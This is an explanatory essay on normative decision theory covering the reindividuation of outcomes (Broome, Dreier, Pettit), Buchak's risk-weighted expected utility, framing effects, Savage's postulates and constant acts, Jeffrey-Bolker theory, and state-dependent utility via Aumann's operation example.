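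The problem is easiest to see with transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. His preferences form a cycle and look irrational.

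To remove the circle, split Fiat into two consequences. Herb's ranking is now

1. Fiat when the alternative is Renault
2. Renault
3. Volkswagen
4. Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen.

This is perfectly transitive. The same method works for any circle, because one can always add the rejected alternative to the description.

The philosopher John Broome used this to attack a view of rationality that many decision theorists hold. David Hume wrote that reason doesn't forbid anyone to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on her finger. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) calls anyone who thinks that no single preference can be irrational a Humean. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circles, while extreme Humeans don't. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out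 Broome's argument step by step. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Some people have preferences that seem reasonable but go in a circle.
3. Splitting a consequence turns the circle into a ranking, so these people don't violate transitivity after all.
4. If any difference is enough for a split, the same is true of every circle, and transitivity forbids nothing.
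5. The only ways to prevent this are to disallow some splits, or to require people to be indifferent between some of the consequences that a split produces.
6. Moderate Humeans can't do either, because both involve saying that some particular preference is irrational in itself.

Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either become extreme or stop being Humeans. This conclusion is awkward for decision theory, which usually requires only coherence.

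Step 4 needs a small qualification, because transitivity still requires Herb to prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". But nobody could offer him that choice, since each option specifies a different alternative. Broome calls such preferences impractical. He claims only that transitivity no longer restricts practical preferences, which are those between things a person could actually choose between. That is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to guide or judge choices.

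### Which differences count

Some splits are clearly legitimate. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss, an acquaintance invites someone to tea and she would like to go. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She has learned from the second offer that people take cocaine at the house, and "tea where people take cocaine" is a different consequence from "tea", whatever one thinks about rationality. Her preference between tea and staying at home therefore only seems to have reversed.

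Broome's own example is harder. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would then be cowardly. He thinks choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured rather than cowardly. If we split "home" into two outcomes, according to whether he has turned down mountaineering, his preferences become transitive.

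To explain why Maurice seems more reasonable than Herb, Broome proposes treating two consequences as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Alternatively, we can allow every split but add rational requirements of indifference, which forbid preferences between consequences that don't differ in such a way. A share in Fiat pays the same return whatever else was on offer, so Herb must be indifferent between his two versions of Fiat, and his preferences are circular again. Maurice may split "home" if staying there really would be cowardly.

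This gives the right answers, but mainly because we already knew them. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. We can't tell whether that justifies a split until we have decided whether it is rational for him to care about feeling silly, which is what we wanted the rule to settle. And if his feeling silly counts, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat shouldn't.

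The philosopher James Dreier raises a different difficulty: a good reason might not be the person's own. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences go in a circle, and had never thought about cowardice, he would be irrational even though somebody else could invent an excuse for him.

Dreier proposes splitting a consequence only if the person actually has a preference between the two versions. Thoma points out that this is equivalent to Joyce's rule. We can ask Maurice whether he prefers staying at home, when Rome was the only alternative, to going mountaineering. If he says yes, and this is why his preferences go in a circle, they are rational even if nobody else approves of his reasons.

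Since Maurice could never face that choice, we have to rely on what he tells us. This is probably fine for Maurice, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it would work for the Allais choices. A person might say that she avoided Risky 1 because she would have regretted it. This doesn't show that she divides up the consequences as the theorist does, or even that she thinks of regret as part of a consequence.

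Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail Dreier's test. Mauricette prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because in Rome she would feel homesick if she knew she could have stayed at home. Her preferences form the same circle as Maurice's, yet she would rather go mountaineering than stay at home whatever the alternative to staying at home had been. For her, Rome is the consequence to split. Dreier could extend his test to cover this, but a person would then need to consider a long list of impossible choices before she could call herself rational.

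Herb also seems to pass Dreier's test, if he sincerely hates buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. So hardly anyone fails the test except people whose circular preferences are careless. A moderate Humean might still be content with a test that rules out so little.

Philip Pettit proposes that consequences differ only if they differ in some quality the person cares about. What she cares about isn't defined by her preferences among consequences. Maurice cares about cowardice, so "home" is two consequences for him. If Herb cares only about returns, Fiat is one consequence and his circular preferences are irrational. This is closer to common sense than Dreier's rule. But it requires knowing what people care about before looking at their preferences, whereas Savage's theory was meant to let us derive their values from their preferences. Pettit accepts this and, according to Mamou, thinks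 decision theorists have to rely on our ordinary understanding of other people to judge which consequences are the same.

### Concerns about the whole act

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that some concerns don't belong in the description of any single consequence. Someone who takes Safe 1 may want it to be certain that she gets $1 million, which is different from wanting to feel certain. It is certain because all 100 tickets pay at least $1 million, so the certainty is a feature of the whole row rather than of any one ticket. How widely the possible prizes vary and the probability of a loss are also features of the whole row.

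Buchak's theory includes such concerns in the formula for an act's value. The formula ranks the act's consequences from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst, since the decision maker is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each step up in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of reaching at least that level and r is a function that represents her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to any improvement that isn't certain.

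Suppose she has this r, and that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2.

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky 1 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| Safe 2 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Risky 2 | 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.02 |

She takes Safe 1 and Risky 2, as many people do. With this r, any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same pattern. The theory allows these choices without splitting "$0" into different consequences or assuming enormous regret.

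The drawback is that we must give up the sure-thing principle. Savage and Broome defend it by arguing that a reason for choosing one act over another must come from states in which the acts have different consequences. Tickets 1–89 pay $1 million under both Safe 1 and Risky 1, so they can't provide such a reason. Anyone who values certainty will disagree, because Safe 1 guarantees $1 million only because these tickets pay it too. Broome admits that his argument assumes that reasons can be separated state by state, which Buchak denies.

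A better argument against her comes from making the choices in stages. Suppose the decision maker first learns whether her ticket is among 1–89, and chooses a lottery only if it isn't. She then faces the same choice in both problems, between a certain $1 million and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. If she decides the same way both times, she will go against her initial preference in one of them. She might even pay not to be told about her ticket, which seems strange when the information is free and relevant.

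Some defenders of Allais's pattern reply that she can make a plan at the start and stick to it. This avoids the cost, but she must then treat two identical-looking choices differently because of prizes she can no longer win. Whether that is irrational seems much the same question as whether the sure-thing principle is correct, so the argument may not persuade anyone who already rejected the principle.

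### Consequences that fit only one place

Thoma mentions another option, proposed by Richard Pettigrew, which is to redescribe the consequences so that Buchak's cautious decision makers fit within expected utility theory. Ticket 100 in Risky 1 might then bring "nothing, from a lottery with a 99% chance of at least $1 million". This description satisfies Joyce's rule because it includes the feature of the act that the decision maker cares about.

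But no lottery could have this consequence on every ticket, because it would then have no chance of paying anything. Savage's theory requires preferences over such impossible acts, including constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that some philosophers consider this requirement the main problem with his theorem.

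The omelette table already has the problem on a small scale. One of its consequences is "five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed", which mentions the waste because the cook dislikes it. This consequence can't occur if the sixth egg is rotten, because all five good eggs are then in the omelette. Jeffrey's theory describes consequences most finely, since each one specifies both the act and the state and therefore belongs in only one cell. Jeffrey can accept this because his theory doesn't need to pair a consequence with other states. Savage's theory does, but the more completely a consequence describes what the decision maker cares about, the fewer states it can occur in.

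## Acts as functions from states to consequences

Savage identifies an act with its row in the decision table, so what the cook calls the act, or which hand she uses, matters only if it changes a consequence in a way she cares about. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, counts this way of defining acts among Savage's most important innovations because it connects acts directly to what people are uncertain about and what they value.

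It follows that nobody can prefer one description of a row to another. That sounds harmless, but people often do respond to the description.

### When the wording changes the choice

In 1982 McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group saw how many patients out of 100 would be alive at three points in time.

| Treatment | After the treatment | After one year | After five years |
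|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Another group saw the numbers of deaths instead: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. The facts were the same, but 18% of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the second.

Savage's theory can't represent a patient whose choice depends on the wording, because she would have to prefer surgery to radiation and also radiation to surgery. She cares about surviving, and doesn't notice that the two sets of figures are equivalent. One could remove the contradiction by splitting the consequences, as in the Allais choices, and treating "34 alive" and "66 dead" as different things to care about, but this seems to be the wrong explanation of her choice.

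*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) treats an act as a description, like a small computer program. Acts are built from simple choices, such as "have surgery", and tests, which are statements that are either true or false. A decision maker can combine these into instructions of the form "if this test is true, do *a*, otherwise do *b*", and she has preferences over the instructions. The theory derives states, consequences, probabilities and utilities from these preferences.

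Logic alone allows four combinations of true and false for the tests "90 out of 100 patients survive the operation" and "10 out of 100 patients die in the operation". A patient who sees that the tests are equivalent rules out the two combinations in which only one is true, but a patient who doesn't see this may keep all four as possible states. For her, "if 90 survive, have surgery" and "if 10 die, have surgery" are different functions, so she can maximise expected utility over her states and still change her mind when the wording changes.

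The same approach applies to a survey by Benartzi and Thaler in which employees divided their pension savings between two funds. Fund A held stocks in both versions of the survey, while fund B held bonds in one and half stocks, half bonds in the other. Many people split their money evenly in both versions, which put 50% of it in stocks in the first and 75% in the second. In another experiment, people would pay more for insurance that covered hospital treatment for any disease than for insurance that covered it for any reason. The second policy pays whenever the first does, so on Savage's account this preference makes no sense unless people dislike getting more money.

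These decision makers still have to be consistent. Blume and colleagues rely on a requirement called cancellation, which is related to the sure-thing principle. For example, a person can't prefer "tea whatever the weather" to "tea if dry, coffee if wet" and also prefer "coffee whatever the weather" to "coffee if dry, tea if wet". The first preference means she wants tea when it is wet, and the second means she wants coffee when it is wet.

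One drawback of the theory is that Blume and colleagues allow people to be unable to compare some options, and the preferences then no longer determine a unique representation. They also cite Grabiszewski's result that if an analyst may choose the states freely, expected utility fits almost any complete, transitive preferences that satisfy a monotonicity condition. This raises the emptiness objection again, now about the choice of states rather than consequences. Blume and colleagues are content to start with a flexible theory and add testable assumptions.

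This seems to describe people better than Savage's theory does, but it matters less for advice. A patient who learns that the two sets of figures are equivalent will treat the two descriptions of surgery as the same act, as Savage assumed.

### Thirty-six acts for one egg

Under the rectangular field assumption, Savage requires preferences over every function from states to consequences, including impossible acts. The omelette table has two states and six different consequences. A function can pair each state with any of the six, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 acts, of which the cook can perform three. With ten states and ten consequences, there would be ten billion (10¹⁰) acts, as Herrmann (2023) notes in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*.

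Some of the other 33 acts are easy to understand. One gives a six-egg omelette with nothing to wash if the egg is good and a plain five-egg omelette if it is rotten, which the cook could achieve if she could tell a rotten egg by its shell. But each of the six consequences appears in only one column of the table, so only 3 × 3 = 9 of the 36 acts assign each state a consequence listed for that state. The other 27, including all six constant acts, assign at least one state a consequence that the table lists only for the other state.

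Savage can't drop the constant acts, because his theory uses them to determine what a person values. As *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains, a person's ranking of constant acts reveals her ranking of consequences. Her ranking of acts with two possible consequences then reveals which events she considers more likely. For example, if the cook prefers a bet that pays $100 when the egg is good to one that pays $100 when it rains, she thinks a good egg is more likely than rain.

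To turn these comparisons into exact probabilities, Savage assumes that the states are detailed enough to divide any event into very unlikely pieces, for example by including the results of a long series of coin tosses. With only two states, the ranking of all 36 acts would usually be consistent with a range of probabilities. Once the probabilities are exact, constant acts help measure utility. A five-egg omelette has utility 80 for the cook if she is indifferent between having one for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of a six-egg omelette and a 20% chance of a ruined one.

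No cook can guarantee a six-egg omelette, because if the sixth egg is rotten, she would have to make one from five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu call this a miracle in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. The constant act "no omelette, five good eggs destroyed" has the same problem, because it would have to destroy the five eggs even if the sixth was good and went into the saucer. The cook could drop the bowl, but then she would either waste the sixth egg too or end up with a one-egg omelette.

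The same problem arises in examples other than the omelette. Gaifman and Liu describe a traveller who chooses to fly and finds that the airline has cancelled the flight. She can't arrive by plane in that state, but Savage's theory requires her to judge how much she would like doing so.

### Treating the extra acts as hypothetical

One could defend the extra acts as thought experiments, since preferences over acts that nobody can perform sometimes make sense. The cook can't see through eggshells, but she can sensibly wish she could. She would then add the egg only if it was good, which has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, compared with 93 for the saucer. Knowing about the egg in advance is therefore worth 5 points to her, the same amount she loses by washing the saucer.

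Gaifman and Liu accept that the cook can imagine a miracle, such as a six-egg omelette made from five good eggs, but they doubt that she can take it seriously enough to weigh it alongside her real options.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised a further objection to Ramsey's theory, which Herrmann says applies equally to Savage's. Suppose someone is offered an act that leads to nuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and to fine weather if it lands tails. To take the offer seriously, she would have to believe something very strange about whoever was making it, which would mean "altering his sober judgements about the causes of war and weather". Her answer would then reflect the altered beliefs rather than the existing ones it was meant to measure.

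The response also weakens the connection between preference and choice. Savage explained "she prefers f to g" roughly as "she would choose f if she had to decide between them". But nobody can observe a choice between two miracles, so we would have to ask people what they would choose and trust their answers, much as we had to trust Maurice about staying at home.

### Two constant acts are enough

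Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theorem mostly holds without the assumption that every consequence has a constant act. They instead assume just two constant acts, which the decision maker doesn't rank equally.

For the cook, the two prizes could be breakfast at a café and no breakfast, as long as in either case she doesn't care whether the egg is good. Both are possible whether the egg is good or rotten. We can give "no breakfast" utility 0 and "café breakfast" utility 1. Bets with these two prizes are enough to find all her probabilities.

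To find the utility of a six-egg omelette, consider the act "six-egg omelette if the egg is good, no breakfast if it is rotten". Compare it with acts that give her a café breakfast in only some of the states in which the egg is good, and no breakfast otherwise. Suppose she is indifferent when those states have a total probability of 0.72. Since the egg is good with probability 0.9, we have

0.9 × u(six-egg omelette) = 0.72,

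so the utility of the omelette is 0.8. The omelette appears only in states where the egg is good, so nobody has to imagine a miracle.

Gaifman and Liu's construction removes the miracles but still allows unrealistic acts that depend on knowledge the decision maker doesn't have. It lets her combine two acts by following one if an event occurs and the other if it doesn't. Combining the cook's three acts this way gives exactly the nine acts above, including the one that requires seeing through the shell.

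The method also covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, which Savage called gambles. Savage noted that we could round the length of a human life to the nearest second and ignore lives of more than a thousand years, which leaves finitely many possible lengths. But he rejected this reasoning because he thought it would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage was trying to explain what probability means for a person making decisions, and such a person only ever chooses between finitely many options with finitely many consequences. This seems right, and the restriction is a minor one that is worth accepting to get rid of the miracles.

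A more serious limitation is that two constant acts must exist. If a cook would spend breakfast in the café regretting a good egg left at home, then going to the café has a different consequence depending on whether the egg is good. If every consequence includes the state in which it occurs, as in Jeffrey's theory, there are no constant acts.

*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) also derives expected utility using a very small set of acts, only two of them constant. But it takes the utilities of consequences as given, so it can't achieve Savage's aim of recovering them from preferences.

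### Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey, with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, avoided the problem by giving up the division into acts, states and consequences. In their theory all three are propositions, which can be true or false, such as "the cook uses the saucer", "the egg is good" and "there is a six-egg omelette". Each proposition has both a probability and a desirability. Its desirability measures how good it would be to learn that it was true.

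Let S₁, S₂ and so on be propositions of which exactly one is true. The desirability of any proposition A with non-zero probability is

Des(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A)·Des(A and Sᵢ),

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given A, and the sum leaves out any Sᵢ that A rules out. If A is an act and the propositions Sᵢ are states, this is the evidential version of expected utility from Newcomb's problem. But A can be anything else too.

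Suppose the cook thinks there is an 80% chance that she will use the saucer and a 20% chance that she will use the bowl, whatever the condition of the egg.

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Saucer and good egg | 0.72 | 95 |
| Saucer and rotten egg | 0.08 | 75 |
| Bowl and good egg | 0.18 | 100 |
| Bowl and rotten egg | 0.02 | 0 |

In Jeffrey's theory, the saucer has desirability 93 and the bowl has 90, as in Savage's. But we can also calculate Des(good egg) = 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 100 = 96 and Des(rotten egg) = 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 0 = 60. The cook hopes that the egg is good, and these desirabilities measure how much better that news would be than news that it is rotten. Savage's theory can't measure this because it assigns no utility to states.

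Jeffrey's theory doesn't need impossible acts, because it builds new propositions only with "not", "and" and "or". The cook rules out "the egg is rotten and there is a six-egg omelette", so she doesn't have to rank it. She may have to rank "there will be a war or fine weather", but she can do so without imagining that a coin toss could cause a war.

An example from Herrmann shows that "or" works differently from a gamble. He would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars than have fine weather next week, but he prefers the news "war or fine weather" to the news "war or a billion dollars". Suppose that war has probability 0.0001 and desirability −1,000, fine weather has probability 0.5 and desirability 1, and the money has probability 0.000001 and desirability 100. If no two of these can happen together, "war or fine weather" has a desirability of about 0.8, because it almost certainly means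 fine weather. "War or a billion dollars" has a desirability of about −989, because it almost certainly means war.

Gambles could offer either prize at the same chance, so the gamble with the better prize would always be better. Jeffrey's theory instead requires that if two propositions can't both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true ranks between them. A second requirement uses such comparisons to test whether two propositions are equally likely.

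### What Jeffrey's theory can't determine

In Savage's theorem, a person's preferences determine a single assignment of probabilities, and they determine utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. Bolker showed that preferences over propositions usually determine less than this.

For example, suppose Ann thinks dry and wet weather are equally likely tomorrow and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. Beth gives dry weather a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and wet weather a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. Both prefer dry weather to no news and no news to wet weather, since no news has desirability 0 for each.

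The agreement can extend to every proposition. Multiplying Ann's probability for each proposition by 1 + Des/2, where Des is her desirability for it, and dividing that desirability by the same number gives Beth's figures. This keeps the desirabilities in the same order, so Ann and Beth have identical preferences, even though only Beth thinks that dry weather is more likely than wet. Somebody who knew all their preferences couldn't tell which of them had which beliefs.

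This works only if 1 + Des/2 is always positive, so Ann can't give any proposition a desirability of −2 or less. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, every adjustment of this kind fails for some proposition, and the probabilities are unique. But this asks a lot of a person, who must always be able to think of something better and something worse, without limit. Joyce instead adds judgements about which propositions are more likely, so beliefs no longer come from preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions Richard Bradley's approach, which adds more structure to the things a person ranks.

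Elliott points out that Jeffrey's theory also gives up some of the connection to behaviour. A person can choose to use a saucer, but she can't choose whether the egg is good, so a preference for a good egg is a state of mind rather than a disposition to choose. This is a drawback for anyone hoping to explain beliefs and desires by behaviour. It matters less to someone who just wants to make a decision, since she presumably already has some idea of what she believes.

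### Decision makers who are part of the world

Savage's table separates the person who acts from the world she acts on. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, argue that this is a mistake for a decision maker who regards herself as part of the world. Herrmann's earlier dissertation gives the argument in more detail. It goes roughly like this:

1. A decision maker is part of the world, so she should be able to have beliefs about herself in the same way as about anything else.
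2. A model of her reasoning should therefore include everything she reasons about, including her own acts. They call this richness.
3. The model should not include anything that she is certain can't happen. They call this austerity.
4. Savage's theory gives her no probabilities for her own acts and doesn't describe how she finds out which acts are available.
5. Savage's theory makes her rank acts that she thinks are impossible.
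6. So the theory leaves out things it should include, and includes things it should leave out.

Learning that an act is available can also change how probable the states are. When a stranger offers to protect a driver's parked car, the driver gains an option, but she also learns that there are people on the street who make such offers. A ranking of acts she made before parking can't take account of this, because it uses the probabilities she had then. Savage's theory works only if she fills in the table of acts, states and consequences after hearing the offer.

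Austerity seems too strict. It was useful for the cook to ask what she would do if she could see through the shell, even though she was certain she couldn't. A weaker form that forbade only miracles would be compatible with Gaifman and Liu's version of Savage's theory.

The missing probabilities are a more serious problem for some uses of the theory than for others. Elliott distinguishes between complete and partial models of a person's beliefs. If Savage's probabilities are only a partial model, the cook may still have beliefs about what she will do that the theory leaves out. A partial model is enough for choosing between the bowl and the saucer, but not for Herrmann and colleagues, who want a model of the decision maker's whole view of the world.

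By this standard Jeffrey's theory isn't complete either, as Herrmann admits. It contains the propositions "the cook uses the saucer" and "the egg is good", but doesn't identify which of them she can choose. Herrmann suggests looking at how her probabilities respond to news. If the cook heard that a third of the eggs from that shop were rotten, the saucer would become much better than the bowl, and she would become more confident that she would use it. If she heard that nearly all of them were fresh, she would expect to use the bowl. The probabilities of her acts follow their desirability, and Herrmann takes this as a sign that she considers them under her control. The probability she gives to the egg being good doesn't depend on how much she wants it to be.

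### Probabilities for one's own acts

This suggestion assumes that the cook can assign a probability to her own choice while she is still making it. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that anyone can do this, while Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek think people do it routinely. Hájek gives the example that he is about to have a glass of wine and is highly confident, but not certain, that he will choose the red.

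The question doesn't arise in Savage's theory, which assigns probabilities to sets of states. The states are the same whichever act the cook picks, so no set of states amounts to "the cook uses the saucer". Elliott points out that the theory also assigns no probability to most consequences. It gives no probability that the cook will have an omelette for breakfast, whereas with the figures in Jeffrey's table that probability is 98%.

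Spohn argues that people's probabilities are reflected in the odds at which they will bet, and that nobody has such odds for her own acts. The saucer is better than the bowl by 3 points. If somebody offers the cook a bet that she will use the bowl, she will accept if winning adds more than 3 points, because she can then use the bowl and be sure of winning. Her stake can be 1 point or 1,000, since she won't lose it. So there are no particular odds at which she stops being willing to bet.

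In Levi's version, the bet is on the act she already prefers. She should be willing to pay almost $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if she uses the saucer, because she can guarantee that it pays. Her betting odds therefore suggest that she is certain to use the saucer, even if she hasn't decided yet.

Rabinowicz and Hájek reply, rightly it seems, that the bet changes what it is meant to measure. A cook who thinks she will probably use the saucer will change her mind if she can win 4 points by using the bowl. Her willingness to bet on the bowl then shows what she would do after receiving the offer, not how likely she thought she was to use the bowl before it. Joyce adds that a person who has made up her mind may well be certain what she will do, but this doesn't mean she was certain while deciding.

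The betting argument would also rule out probabilities for future acts, as Rabinowicz points out, yet most people on Spohn's side accept that we can have those. Elliott is confident today that he will choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and after choosing it he will be confident that he did. If Spohn is right, Elliott's belief about the drink disappears while he is choosing and then comes back. The usual Bayesian rule for updating beliefs doesn't allow this.

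Spohn has a better argument, which is that probabilities for acts have no role in making a decision. He is correct in the omelette example. If the cook's probability of using the saucer falls from 80% to 50%, the desirabilities of using the saucer and using the bowl stay the same. Only the desirability of news about the egg changes. The desirability of learning that it is rotten falls from 60 to 37.5, because she is now more likely to break it into the bowl. But it doesn't follow that she has no probabilities for her acts. Elliott compares them with her hope that the egg is good, which she obviously has even though it has no role in Savage's theory either.

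Herrmann thinks another of Levi's arguments is the strongest. Suppose the cook is certain that she will choose rationally and has worked out that the saucer is best. If she can have probabilities for her acts, she must give the bowl a probability of zero. But then the bowl no longer seems to be an option for her, and the advice to choose the best option is empty, because only one is left.

This is a real problem for somebody who is certain that she is rational and has finished her calculations, but most people meet neither condition. A cook who is still working out the expected utilities, or who knows that she sometimes breaks eggs into the bowl out of habit, can give both acts a positive probability and still benefit from the advice.

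## Utility functions and their separation from beliefs

So far the cook's probabilities and utilities have been assumptions. Savage's theorem shows how someone could work them out from her preferences among acts, as long as those preferences satisfy seven postulates. Leaving out some technical detail, they are:

1. She can rank any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
2. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states don't affect her preference between the acts. This is the sure-thing principle.
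3. If she prefers one consequence to another, she also prefers it given any event that isn't null. An event is null if she doesn't care which act she has chosen when it happens.
4. If she would rather bet on one event than on another, this doesn't depend on what the prizes are.
5. She isn't indifferent between all consequences.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing either act's consequence in any one of them wouldn't alter her preference.
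7. If every possible consequence of one act is at least as good as the whole of a second act, the first act is at least as good as the second.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy these postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function P and a utility function u that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The sixth postulate requires infinitely many states, and the seventh matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Pawitan and Lee note that the seventh makes the third redundant, but the third is worth stating because much of the criticism concerns it.

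The zero and unit are arbitrary because changing them never affects a choice. If we double all the cook's utilities and add 10, the saucer's expected utility goes from 93 to 196 and the bowl's from 90 to 190, so the saucer is still better. Other changes can change her choice even if they keep the breakfasts in the same order. If we square the utilities and divide by 100, the saucer's expected utility becomes 86.85 and the bowl's stays at 90, so the cook would switch to the bowl. Her preferences among acts therefore determine both the order of the consequences and how large one difference in utility is compared with another.

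### From bets to numbers

The cook's bets on a fixed prize show which events she considers more likely, and the fourth postulate ensures that the size of the prize doesn't matter.

Savage uses the sixth postulate to turn this order into numbers. Suppose the cook considers all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses equally likely. She would rather bet on a good egg than on any 921 of these results, but would rather bet on any 922 of them than on the egg. Her probability for a good egg must then be between 0.8994 and 0.9004. We could narrow this range as much as we liked by using more tosses.

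Once we have the probabilities, bets on two prizes also reveal the utilities, as with the café breakfast. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) applies the same method to whole acts. In the omelette example, let the better prize be worth as much to the cook as a six-egg omelette with nothing to wash up, and the worse prize as much as a ruined omelette. If using the saucer has an expected utility of 93, she is indifferent between using it and a bet that gives her a 93% chance of the better prize and otherwise the worse one.

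A matching bet always exists for an act that ranks between the two prizes. She prefers the act when the chance of winning is 0 and the bet when it is 1. She must be indifferent at some chance in between, because the sixth postulate rules out a sudden jump from one preference to the other.

Gaifman and Liu point out that any increasing function of these probabilities would put the acts in the same order. For example, we could score the saucer at 0.93² and the bowl at 0.90². We use the probability itself because it makes the value of an act a weighted average of the values of its consequences.

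### The Anscombe–Aumann shortcut

Savage derives all probabilities from preferences, which is why he needs so many states. In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann simplified the derivation by assuming that some probabilities are already known. In their theory, the states are like the results of a horse race, whose probabilities people may disagree about, and the consequences are lotteries with known odds, like spins of a roulette wheel.

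Suppose a wheel has 100 equally likely slots. If the cook is indifferent between winning a prize if the egg is good and winning it if the wheel stops on one of 90 slots, her probability for a good egg is 0.9. Two states are enough for this, because the wheel replaces the coin tosses.

The full proof has two main steps. Anscombe and Aumann first apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to whole acts. This gives every act a total value of the form

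Σ Vₛ(a(s)),

where Vₛ is a separate value function for each state s, and a lottery's value is the average value of its prizes. They then assume that the decision maker ranks lotteries in the same way in every state that isn't null. Two such functions that agree on the ranking of all lotteries can differ only in their zero and unit, so each Vₛ must be a multiple of a single utility function u, plus a constant. If we scale the multiples so that they add up to 1, we can call them probabilities.

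For the cook, the multiples are 0.9 when the egg is good and 0.1 when it is rotten. The same improvement in her breakfast therefore adds nine times as much to an act's total value if the egg is good. Anscombe and Aumann attribute all of this difference to her beliefs, but only the assumption in the second step justifies doing so. Without that assumption, she might think the two states equally likely but care much more about breakfast when the egg is good.

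### Betting on an operation

In Savage's theorem, the third and fourth postulates play the same role as this assumption. The third requires consequences to be ranked the same way in every state. The fourth also constrains attitudes to risk. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains that de Finetti could identify people's beliefs only if they were neutral about risk, whereas Savage allows any attitude to risk that is the same in all states.

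Neither postulate seems to be a requirement of rationality. Insurance economists commonly assume that how much a person values money depends on her health, and this is not considered irrational. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects to the "substantial loss of generality" and says that imposing such restrictions for mathematical elegance is "not good scholarship".

Aumann raised the best-known objection in a letter that the economist Jacques Drèze later published (Aumann 1987, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*). A man's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her death would greatly change his life, and might change how much he values money. If he prefers a bet on her survival, he might think she will live, or he might have little use for money if she died.

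Baccelli calls the man Mr Smith and works out four versions of the case. We can imagine that Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. In each version, $x has a utility of x if she lives.

| Mr Smith if she dies | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she dies | Probability suggested by his bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | depends on the prize |
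| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | below that of an impossible event |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious Mr Smith can bet either on his wife's death or on her survival combined with a one in five draw, which together have a probability of 0.1. If the prize is $100, the bet on death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the prize is $9, the bet on death is worth 1.5 and the other is worth 0.9. He therefore changes his bet when the prize changes, which violates the fourth postulate.

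The ascetic Mr Smith would give up worldly things if his wife died, so more money would then be worse for him. Before the operation he prefers $1 to nothing, because he will probably be glad of it, but if she died he would prefer nothing. This reversal violates the third postulate but not the fourth. He would even rather bet on an impossible event than on his wife's death, because he wouldn't want the prize if she died.

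In these two cases, someone who studied Mr Smith's bets could at least tell that the method had failed. The other two cases are more worrying because his preferences satisfy all seven postulates. If he is devastated, he doesn't care how much money he has after her death, so her death is a null event and Savage's theorem gives it probability zero. Pawitan and Lee mention a similar case, in which a person who doesn't care what happens to her wealth when she dies treats every fatal event as null.

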